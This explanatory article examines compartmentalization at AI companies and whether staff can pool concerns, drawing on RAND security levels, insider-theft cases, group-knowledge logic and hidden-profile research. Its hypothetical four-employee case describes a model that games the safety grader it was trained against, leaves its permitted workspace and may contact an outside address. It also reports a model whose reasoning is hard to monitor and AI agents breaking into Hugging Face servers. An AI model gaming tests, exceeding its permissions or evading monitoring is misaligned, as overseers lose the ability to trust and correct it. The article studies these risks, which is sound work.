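# Compartmentalization at AI companies and whether staff can compare their concerns

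## What is compartmentalization, and what can it hide from the people inside?

Compartmentalization means dividing an organization's sensitive information so that each person sees only the parts their work requires. Armies and intelligence services have long worked this way. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now do it too, because rivals and foreign governments try to steal what they know. The practice limits how much a thief or a disloyal employee can take at once. It also limits how much an honest employee understands of what the company is building, and how freely they can ask colleagues whether they are worried too.

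### Need-to-know, compartments and reading in

The basic rule is need-to-know, which means a person may see information only if a task requires it, regardless of their rank or how much others trust them. According to the *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the person who holds the information decides whether someone else requires it. The holder often must decide without knowing what that colleague has seen.

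A compartment is a set of information together with the list of people who may see and discuss it. NIST calls this kind of grouping "nonhierarchical". Ordinary classification sorts secrets by level, and compartments divide the secrets within a level, so two people with the same top-secret clearance can work in different compartments and know nothing about each other's work.

Reading someone in means formally admitting them to a compartment. According to the US Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), this generally requires an approval, a briefing and an acknowledgement, usually a signed nondisclosure agreement. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07* (2025), a manual for especially restricted programmes, people sign before the briefing, so they promise to keep a secret before they learn what it is. The promise still binds them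 after they leave the job, unless the government releases them from it in writing.

How much compartments hinder work depends on how strictly an organization runs them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, illustrates this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data for an AI company and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under informal need-to-know, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends back a summary. Once the company has formal compartments with codewords, a researcher on the other side writes a sanitized summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those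 two compartments. At the strictest of the report's five levels, Dr. Chen does not know who works in the other compartment, and her question goes through administrators who have no clearance for technical content.

She gets a usable answer every time, but she knows what to ask and which team's work the question concerns. Someone who has only noticed something odd may not know either.

These rules also guard against the organization's own staff. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks information, or hands it over under pressure. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes carelessness and accidents as well as malice. At an AI company, the threat also includes staff misusing or tampering with an unreleased model, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026)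 describes one case of insider theft, in which a jury found that an engineer had taken thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets for China's benefit.

### Four kinds of protected information

"Secrets" is too coarse a word for what an AI company protects, since some restrictions cost its staff far more understanding than others.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it, and RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* called them an AI organization's crown jewels. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quoted OpenAI as saying in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models to no outside company except its partner Microsoft. Weights are files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Some safety research requires direct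 access to them, but most employees could learn that a model is dangerous without being able to copy it. Restricting access to the weights therefore seems to reduce employees' shared awareness of dangers only slightly.

Training methods are harder to contain. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models stronger, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable could leak in a casual conversation at a party. They are worth stealing because better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In an early theft from OpenAI, the intruder took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but never reached the systems that housed the AI itself, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI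 secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Protecting training methods therefore means restricting what employees tell each other.

A method can also be what makes a model risky. In September 2026, outside safety experts wanted to know how OpenAI's model Astra achieved its results. The model appeared to do less of its reasoning in text that people can read. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) explains that this gave researchers little insight into whether the model was hiding something. An employee who doesn't know the method has the same difficulty as the outsiders.

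A company may also restrict access to what it knows about a model's abilities and behaviour in tests. Such findings can embarrass the company or show an attacker what the model could be used for, but they are also the most direct evidence of danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concerns information of this kind, namely early signs of trouble before OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

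Finally, a company can hide the existence or the plans of a whole project. During development, OpenAI limited its o1 model to designated team members under a policy called "information tenting" (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*). Government practice shows how far this can go. When the US president authorized a secret surveillance programme in 2001, only one official in the Justice Department's legal advice office, John Yoo, had access, and he wrote the opinions that supported its legality. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, could not have asked to see the opinions because he did not know they existed. Bybee told the Inspectors General that he learned of Yoo's work from the press.

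### Four employees and one model

In a hypothetical case, a company with these restrictions is about to release a model, and something is wrong. Four employees each notice one thing, and each thing has a harmless explanation.

| Employee | What they see | The harmless explanation | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | The model passes the standard safety test every time, but leaves its permitted workspace in several runs of a version she rewrote by hand | Her rewrite has a bug | The testing team |
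| Training engineer | To save two weeks, his team trained the model against the same automatic grader that the standard test uses | A sensible shortcut; other people check the result | The training team |
| Security engineer | A machine that runs the model contacts an unfamiliar outside address at night | An approved job outside her compartment | The person responsible for that machine |
| Manager | The release date has moved forward, and the test summary reads "passed" | The project is going well | Senior executives and the release team |

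Together, the four observations look bad. The model has had practice at satisfying the grader, so its perfect score is weak evidence of good behaviour. It misbehaves on a test it has not practised on. It may already have reached outside the company, and the release will go ahead based on the perfect score.

Now suppose the company enforces strict rules and everyone obeys them. The tester tells her team lead, who asks the training team whether anything could explain the odd runs. The training lead must decide what the testers need. The choice of grader is part of the secret recipe, and nobody has asked about graders, so he sends a short note on the training data. The training engineer never hears about the odd runs. The security engineer writes to the person responsible for the machine, who believes it is running approved work and says so. The manager asks each team whether anything should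 delay the release, and each says it has found nothing serious enough.

Nobody has lied, and nobody has been lazy.

### Split evidence

Here the evidence of a danger is split between people, so nobody sees the danger. The group still has what logicians call distributed knowledge, which is what its members would know if they pooled everything each of them knows. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the simplest case, in which one member knows a fact and another knows what follows from it. The training engineer knows that the model practised against the grader. The tester knows that such practice would make the standard score unreliable. They can work out that the score is unreliable only if they combine what they know.

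The other two observations are weaker evidence. Strange traffic is a reason to investigate, and a moved deadline is only a reason to do so soon. Compartmentalization can hide a real problem, but it can just as easily keep staff from learning that a concern is unfounded. If they pooled what they knew, the person responsible for the machine might recognize the address as a software supplier's.

Such rules are hard to design because a spy and a tester want the same overview. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting models from hidden tampering, suggests separating the teams that filter training data so that no insider understands the complete pipeline. A footnote adds, "Information compartmentalization has downsides." In the invented case, the tester lacked that understanding of the complete pipeline.

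### Unshared worry

In a version of the story with one change, the head of testing separately sends each of the four employees a full account of the problem and tells them not to discuss it outside their own teams. Each now reads all the evidence instead of a piece of it, and each privately concludes that the release should wait.

The tester then sees the training engineer preparing the release as before, and the engineer sees her running the usual tests. Neither knows whether the other received the account. The manager hears no objections and takes the silence for agreement. Each assumes the others have a good reason to be calm and decides that objecting alone would achieve nothing. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, which occurs when many people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do.

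These employees lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create common knowledge, but private messages with the same content generally do not, as Halpern and Moses point out, because each recipient has to guess what the others know. In practice, the four would not need full common knowledge. It might be enough for the tester to learn that two of her colleagues also want a delay.

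People often confuse split evidence with unshared worry because staff stay quiet in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies. Halpern and Moses call the first remedy "fact discovery", which turns distributed knowledge into something at least one person knows, and the second "fact publication", which turns a fact into common knowledge. A single reviewer with access to all four compartments could put the split evidence together without telling the staff anything. But that wouldn't help four people who have already read the evidence and each think they are the only one worried. A message that three colleagues have raised the same objection would help them, without revealing any weights or training methods.

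One problem can make the other worse. A training engineer who thinks nobody else is uneasy may not bother to report the shortcut, and then even a reviewer with every clearance will not find it.

### Other reasons for silence

Access rules, which govern what employees can learn and whom they may tell, are only one reason people in a company keep quiet. Fear of punishment can silence someone who already knows enough and has permission to speak. For example, a training engineer who is free to discuss a shortcut with his lead may say nothing because the lead approved it and also decides on his promotion. Financial interest can keep people quiet without any rule or threat. A manager who owns shares that will gain value on release may not want a second round of tests.

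One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would have to change for the engineer to speak up. If he reports the connection promptly after reading the tester's results, the access rule was holding him back, but if he still says nothing, his lead or his shares are more likely explanations.

They can also operate together. A nondisclosure agreement adds a penalty for breaking an access rule, so an employee who is unsure what the rule covers may share less than it allows. Monitoring can have a similar effect. In the formal compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, requests for material from several compartments count as a warning sign, because a thief would make them. A tester asking the training, security and release teams about her odd result would make much the same requests. The report recommends whistleblower reporting and protection from its second level upward.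 That gives her somewhere to take a concern, but she would first have to decide that an odd result is one. Meanwhile, the training engineer says nothing, and she cannot tell whether he hasn't seen her results, is afraid of his lead or sees no problem.

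## What do AI companies restrict, and what are they protecting against?

Outsiders know more about compartmentalization at OpenAI than at any other AI company, and most of what they know comes from anonymous sources.

### The record, company by company

In July 2025 the Financial Times described the information tenting OpenAI used while developing o1. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that account, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), tenting walled off a project's code, data and even conversations between teams. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only employees cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, adding that OpenAI later began giving people access to the particular things they needed. The early version was cruder than anything in RAND's story of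 Dr. Chen, who could always get a summary of the restricted work.

OpenAI has nearly confirmed all this. It called the changes part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

A November 2026 Reuters investigation suggests that the tents covered only part of OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository and, at one time, much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The company responded that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and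 that the shared repository contains no model weights or critical details of its models.

Both accounts can be true if OpenAI restricts access to a few prized projects and leaves the rest fairly open. An employee without that access could then read a lot about the company's ordinary work but very little about its newest models, where an unfamiliar danger is most likely to appear.

The five people also told Reuters that staff had been complaining to executives and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. These staff said that OpenAI kept too few secrets from its own employees, and that a foreign government could therefore get its technology relatively easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, expressed a similar view under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice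 velocity for security". The company has since moved towards tighter control. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to its security infrastructure, although only one person gave Reuters that figure.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that the company compartmentalized its "compute multipliers", methods that get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so that very few people could leak all of them. His account is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, but it is three years old, and he has the most reason to describe the rules favorably. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter security standard, ASL-3, which requires two people to authorize access to model weights.

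In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former Anthropic employee said the company's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a leak involving Anthropic's model Mythos showed that the company's practices still fell short of what dangerous capabilities require.

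The public evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and Safe Superintelligence mostly concerns information and models leaving the companies. Google DeepMind told US lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how it publishes its research because of how China might use it, according to The Washington Times (2024). A Meta language model leaked online in 2023, one of the cases RAND cites to show that owners have already lost control of leading models. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. None of this evidence shows which employees at these companies may see which projects.

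All these rules are fairly new. The consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed insiders at several leading companies for a 2024 inquiry coordinated with the US State Department. It heard that staff were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and that individuals were running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Gladstone would not tell The Washington Times which companies it meant, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against a particular company.

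### Theft by insiders and copying by rivals

The best-documented theft is the Google case, because a jury heard the evidence. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

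In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). The judge later set aside the espionage convictions, leaving only those for theft, because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The case shows that one insider could take a broad range of secrets over a year, but it is much weaker evidence of state espionage than the first headlines implied.

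The OpenAI conference-room case is more recent, and no court has decided it yet. On September 30, 2026, the company found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television. FBI agents arrested him the following week, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

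In November, prosecutors further alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox, photographed confidential documents and had ties to the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). He is out on bond, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

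If the charge is right, the target was what executives said to each other, and protecting the model weights would not have stopped a microphone from recording it. A court filing also alleges that the engineer used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that an internal assistant that can search everything may give restricted material to someone who has no permission to see it. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared code may also have deterred thieves by accident, but an AI agent can now sift through it.

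The dispute with the Chinese company DeepSeek is weaker support for tenting than accounts of OpenAI's security changes suggest. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's security changes accelerated after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI believes it has evidence of distillation, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". DeepSeek had not responded when the Financial Times published its report. McKay points out that copying would be hard to prove because DeepSeek published its finished model without its training data.

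Even if OpenAI is right, a rival needs only answers from the product that OpenAI sells to everyone to distill a model, so forbidding an OpenAI tester to discuss o1 with a colleague does nothing to stop distillation. Limits on suspicious accounts would help more. DeepSeek's success supports compartments at most indirectly, by showing how quickly a capable rival can close a gap and so raising the value of whatever OpenAI still kept to itself.

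Compartments are a reasonable defense against insider theft. Even organizations with strict vetting cannot reliably detect a planted or recruited employee, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede, but companies can limit in advance how much any one person can take. With strong compartments, a foreign service has to recruit someone new for each part of the secret. This protects safety as well as commercial interests, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it with no monitoring and none of the developer's restrictions. RAND estimated in 2024 that generating about 750 words this way would cost less than half a cent. Employees who fear what a model could do therefore have good reason to want the company to guard it well.

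### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights gave companies and officials a shared scale for rating how well companies protect them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined each level by the strongest attacker that a company could expect to stop. At level 1, a company could expect to stop amateurs. Even at level 5, the highest, it could only "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

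RAND wants companies to reduce the number of people authorized to access model weights, and its newsletter lists this among the steps RAND thinks they can take right away. According to the report, this need not disrupt work much, because most people who use the weights never need to read or copy the file. They can query the model through an interface built to resist copying. A company can therefore let thousands of people study how a model behaves while keeping the number who could copy its weights very small.

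Training methods have no such interface. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to them in July 2026, keeping the five classes of attacker and making compartments the main defence. Their framework supplements the older one.

| Level | Attacker the company should be able to stop | Compartments around training methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Informal need-to-know, resting on managers' judgement |
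| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Named compartments with access lists, separate nondisclosure agreements and monitoring of what passes between them |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Physical isolation; staff of the top compartments belong to one only |

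The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for anyone trying to compare concerns. At level 2, a team lead can tell a colleague about an odd result if the lead thinks she should hear about it, but at level 3 the same conversation needs authorization and leaves a record. According to the paper, companies can likely begin on level 3 today, while levels 4 and 5 may require help from government. Level 5 could mean housing researchers on site.

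The experts who shaped the framework were there mainly to consider theft. Of the 20 at RAND's workshop, one had expertise in AI safety and one in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and three in human intelligence attacks such as recruiting or coercing staff. They argued hard about the harm strong security could do to productivity, collaboration and company culture, but both sides accepted that it was needed and that it had these drawbacks. Whether staff would still notice a dangerous model under these rules was not among the main disagreements listed.

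The scale can accommodate that concern because a company may choose different levels for different assets. The paper's example is a company that holds weights at level 4 and methods at level 2. Hardly anyone there could copy the model, but a tester could still ask the training team how they had made it.

### Secrecy meant to slow AI down

Some organizations restrict knowledge because they fear it would speed up dangerous progress, no matter who learns it. This concern has little to do with losing money or a competitive lead.

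Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published its internal policy on restricting "infohazards" in 2022, meaning information that would bring forward the arrival of AI with general, human-level abilities. Code that trains models faster is one example. Another is the fact that Conjecture is interested in a technique others have already published, because its interest might draw attention to the idea. The company classifies its projects as public, private or secret. Anyone may hear about a public project, named groups may hear about a private one, and a secret project has a written list of the individuals who know about it.

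Conjecture limits secrets to small groups because it believes every extra person makes a leak more likely. Someone on a secret project may tell colleagues that they work on one, but nothing more. Ideally, only people who need to know should learn how many secret projects exist or who works on them. Staff share secret material by word of mouth where possible and keep it out of documents. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including the company's leaders, loses their job.

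This is close to the strictest level of secrecy on RAND's scale, at a small company whose stated purpose was safety. The policy is explicitly meant to prevent accidental leaks and leaves spies to other measures. So a policy that isn't designed to stop theft can still keep employees from knowing what their colleagues are building.

Conjecture foresaw part of the problem. One coordinator, its chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project, so someone could always piece together evidence that is split across projects. But he also directs the company's strategy and decides whether a leak was deliberate. An employee worried about the strategy would be taking that worry to the person who set it. In its policy, Conjecture also acknowledges the strain on everyone else. Most of its staff were young immigrants who got most of their social life from colleagues, and it predicts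 that "particularly scary projects" will make people more likely to talk. It suggests adding a trusted person to a project for emotional support, who would know the outline but not the details. It does not guarantee this, and it says it should by default avoid employing people who have trouble keeping secrets.

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. It did this partly in the hope that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each idea should be made public. An "undisclosed by default" policy mainly keeps results from the public. It does not by itself stop two colleagues from comparing notes, as a "need to know" policy can.

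It is hard to judge how much time either policy gained. An unpublished method delays rivals only until someone else finds it, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think may take weeks for some methods and years for others. They also say it is highly contested whether spreading general improvements in AI does more harm than good. Conjecture's argument holds only if it does more harm, and if Conjecture's own ideas are good enough to matter.

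A case from December 2026 depends on neither assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and had told the US government about them. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and saw no immediate threat to the public. The danger still doesn't depend on how fast AI advances, because a criminal can use a method for breaking a code as soon as he reads it. The companies were restricting the results of their AI research, and could do so without further restricting access to the model that helped produce them.

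### What a thief gains and what staff lose

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has a working model. If the company restricts only copying the weights, staff lose little. Even research on the model's inner workings can continue if a few people do it on secured machines and are allowed to tell others what they find.

Stolen training methods take longer to benefit a thief than stolen weights do, because using them requires chips, data and skilled engineers. But the thief can then apply them to every later model, which makes some methods more valuable than any single set of weights. When companies restrict access to these methods, staff can't tell what a test result means. Yet the tester in the earlier example was missing only one fact, the choice of grader, and it would have been of very little use to a thief.

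A rival can use a company's plans, or the knowledge that a project exists, to decide where to put its own effort. RAND suggests a separate compartment for future research directions, and Conjecture treated even its interest in a technique as a secret. Of the four restrictions, this is probably the most damaging for staff, because it leaves them unable even to ask, as Jay Bybee was at the Justice Department.

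That leaves what a company knows about its models' abilities and behaviour. If a company can secure the weights and still let staff read test results, it avoids much of the conflict between security and shared awareness. The technical case for this is strong. Reading that a model left its permitted workspace in 3 runs out of 100 does not help anyone copy the model. None of RAND's security levels for weights depends on hiding such results, and the framework allows a company to guard its weights far more tightly than its other information.

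Test results can be harmful to share, though. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its benchmark scores, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A record of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack, and in the cryptography case the finding itself was dangerous. A company can often deal with this by sharing the conclusion without the details. For example, it can tell staff that a model found serious weaknesses in a widely used code without saying which code or how the model found them. But a sceptical colleague may want the missing details before agreeing that there is a problem.

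The larger difficulty is administrative. Conjecture seals off whole projects because, according to its policy, tracking a hundred separate secrets is harder than tracking one, and it accepts that "more things will be made part of secret packages than needed". OpenAI's early tents seem to have worked the same way, restricting a project's code, data and conversation to the people inside the tent. Under such a rule, a worrying test result becomes secret because of the project it came from, whether or not it would help a thief. Conjecture allows the members of a secret project to agree on a written list of facts they may share more widely, but someone has to think of adding the test results.

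## How can a danger go unseen when every part of it is known to someone?

If a worrying test result is kept within the project that produced it, the testers know about it, and in a sense the company does too. But a company can know something in this sense even if no single person there does.

### What a group knows

Halpern and Moses describe several ways a group can know a fact. The weakest is distributed knowledge, which means the members would know the fact if they pooled everything they knew. The group's knowledge is stronger if at least one member knows the fact, stronger still if every member does, and strongest if the fact is common knowledge. Each state implies the weaker ones, but a group can easily have distributed knowledge of a fact that no member knows.

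*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) gives an example. Alice and Betty each have a daughter, who may be at the playground or at the library. Each girl must phone her mother if she is at the playground without the other. Suppose neither phone rings. Alice then knows that her daughter isn't at the playground without Betty's, and Betty knows that hers isn't there without Alice's, but neither mother knows whether the girls are in the same place. They can work out that the girls are together if each tells the other that her phone hasn't rung, but that hardly seems worth mentioning.

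Halpern and Moses give the example of a deadlock, in which several computer programs wait for each other in a circle, so none can continue. Each program may have a record only of the one it is waiting for, and the circle appears only when a detection procedure combines those records.

### Five weak clues

These definitions deal in certainties, whereas employees mostly have hints. A calculation with invented numbers comes closer to their position.

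Suppose that 2% of new models have some serious danger, so the odds of danger start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Five employees each notice one thing that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Suppose the clues are also independent, so they don't share a source or an error. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each clue then multiplies the odds of danger by three.

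| Clues pooled | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 to 49 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 9 to 49 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 27 to 49 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 81 to 49 | 62.3% |
| 5 | 243 to 49 | 83.2% |

If people report a danger only when they think it is more than 25% likely, nobody reports this one. Each employee's silence is reasonable, because an alarm based on one such clue would be false about 94% of the time. Two employees who compared notes would still not reach the 25% threshold, but three would pass it and report the danger.

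The company could ask staff to report anything above 5%, but this would produce many false alarms. Suppose each clue turns up in 30% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. At least one of the five employees would then file a report on about 41% of safe models, and roughly 24 out of every 25 models with a report would be safe. A low threshold is useful only if somebody combines the reports before acting on them.

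The 83% also depends heavily on the assumptions. If each clue were only 1.5 times as likely when there is a danger as when there isn't, all five together would give 13%, and even a group that had pooled everything would stay silent. If instead all five employees were reacting to the same faulty dashboard, they would have only one clue between them, and the right figure would be 5.8%. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a general failure to allow for repetition when weighing evidence. Compartments could make this mistake more likely, because employees may not be allowed to know that two odd results came from the same tool.

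Pooling can also reduce concern. If five other employees each have an equally strong reassuring clue, combining all ten clues brings the probability back to 2%. With the rates above, a person who looks and sees nothing also has a mild reason to think the model is safe. If ten people looked and only five noticed something, the pooled probability is about 59%, and if twenty looked, it is about 10%. Anyone adding up concerns therefore needs to know how many people looked.

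They also need the facts behind each concern. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each therefore leans towards guilty, and a procedure that combines their verdicts as if they were independent will convict. If they share all their facts, they have three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones, and they acquit. A company that counted its worried employees without pooling what they know could make the same mistake.

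The calculation understates the benefit of pooling in one respect, because it treats every clue as a small warning by itself. In the earlier story, the training engineer's choice of grader was barely a warning, and he would not have reported it under any sensible threshold. It mattered because it changed what the tester's perfect scores meant.

### Groups that were free to talk

Psychologists have spent four decades testing whether people who are free to talk combine what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four bad points. The students read descriptions of the candidates and handed them back before discussing the choice in groups of four.

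In some groups, every member had read everything. In the others, each member had read all of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, though the members had read all eight between them. The researchers had told everyone that colleagues might have different information. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information.

Discussion made things worse for some groups. In one version of the split, where the facts everyone had read favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups that chose A had all, by chance, started with at least two members who preferred him.

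This kind of task is called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone has point to a worse option, and the facts that reveal the better one are spread among the members. Stasser and Titus offer two reasons why groups fail at it. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning a given fact, a fact that four people know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance. The second is that people argue for what they already prefer, so they tend to bring up facts that support it.

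Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with split information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all of it, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. The groups made better decisions when they brought up more of their unshared facts, with a correlation of 0.56, according to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time on facts that everyone already had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

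These experiments probably exaggerate how often real groups fail. Researchers design the tasks so that the shared facts suggest the wrong answer, whereas in ordinary work the shared facts often support the right one. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment also had to work from memory and had little at stake.

A more recent experiment is closer to a safety problem, and its results are less bleak. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), one task asks a group to decide where to evacuate. Everyone knows that a bridge leads to one of the towns. One person knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across three such tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before talking and 38.5% afterwards, so talking closed a little over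 half of the gap to the 60.4% achieved when everyone had all the facts from the start.

Exchanging facts may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people their own share of the facts and then a written discussion in which a group exchanged all of them. The participants still hardly ever found the best answer. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail even after a complete exchange, because people give more weight to information that fits their first preference. A training engineer who already believes his shortcut was sensible may hear about the tester's odd runs and still blame her rewrite.

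So abolishing access rules would not by itself pool the evidence, although strict rules probably make pooling harder. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams share less information when their members' knowledge overlaps less. Compartments deliberately reduce that overlap. According to Nicholson and colleagues, making it clear who knows what is one of the few measures that have improved both the exchange of information and the final decision. At the strictest of RAND's levels, Dr. Chen can't find out who works in the other compartment or what they know.

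Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found, in an experiment with 135 groups of three, that groups also decided better when their members disagreed before the discussion (*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*). In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups solved the problem when they exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first. This creates a difficulty for a company that also has to deal with pluralistic ignorance, because the cure for that is to let people know what their colleagues think. The company would probably do better to collect the facts before sharing those opinions.

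Teams of AI agents can have the same problem. Li and colleagues ran 65 hidden-profile tasks on 15 language models, most of which are now well behind the best models. Teams of agents with split information were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the information, and larger teams did worse. The agents could use a fact once another agent had disclosed it, but they rarely asked what information the others had.

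Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, added a controller that decides at each turn which agent should speak and what to ask it. For example, it might ask the agent that has said least for one relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. This improved accuracy, and in some cases the teams did better than teams in which every agent had seen all the evidence. It is unknown whether the method would work as well with people, but the result suggests that a company might gain more from asking its staff good questions than from showing all of them all the information.

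### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The cause was a failure in one of its solid rocket boosters, which relied on rubber seals called O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. Boosters had been coming back damaged for years, and investigators accused managers of breaking rules to hide the problem.

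Vaughan (1998), a sociologist, disagrees in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. She reconstructed nine years of decisions about the boosters from interviews and official records and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She attributes much of the failure to "structural secrecy", her term for how an organization's structure keeps people from knowing and understanding what goes on elsewhere in it.

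A danger can go unseen even when nobody hides anything. As an organization grows, people in one part of it can't see what people in another part are doing. Specialists use language that outsiders don't follow. Executive summaries have to leave things out. Rules meant to spread information can give people so much paper that they stop reading it.

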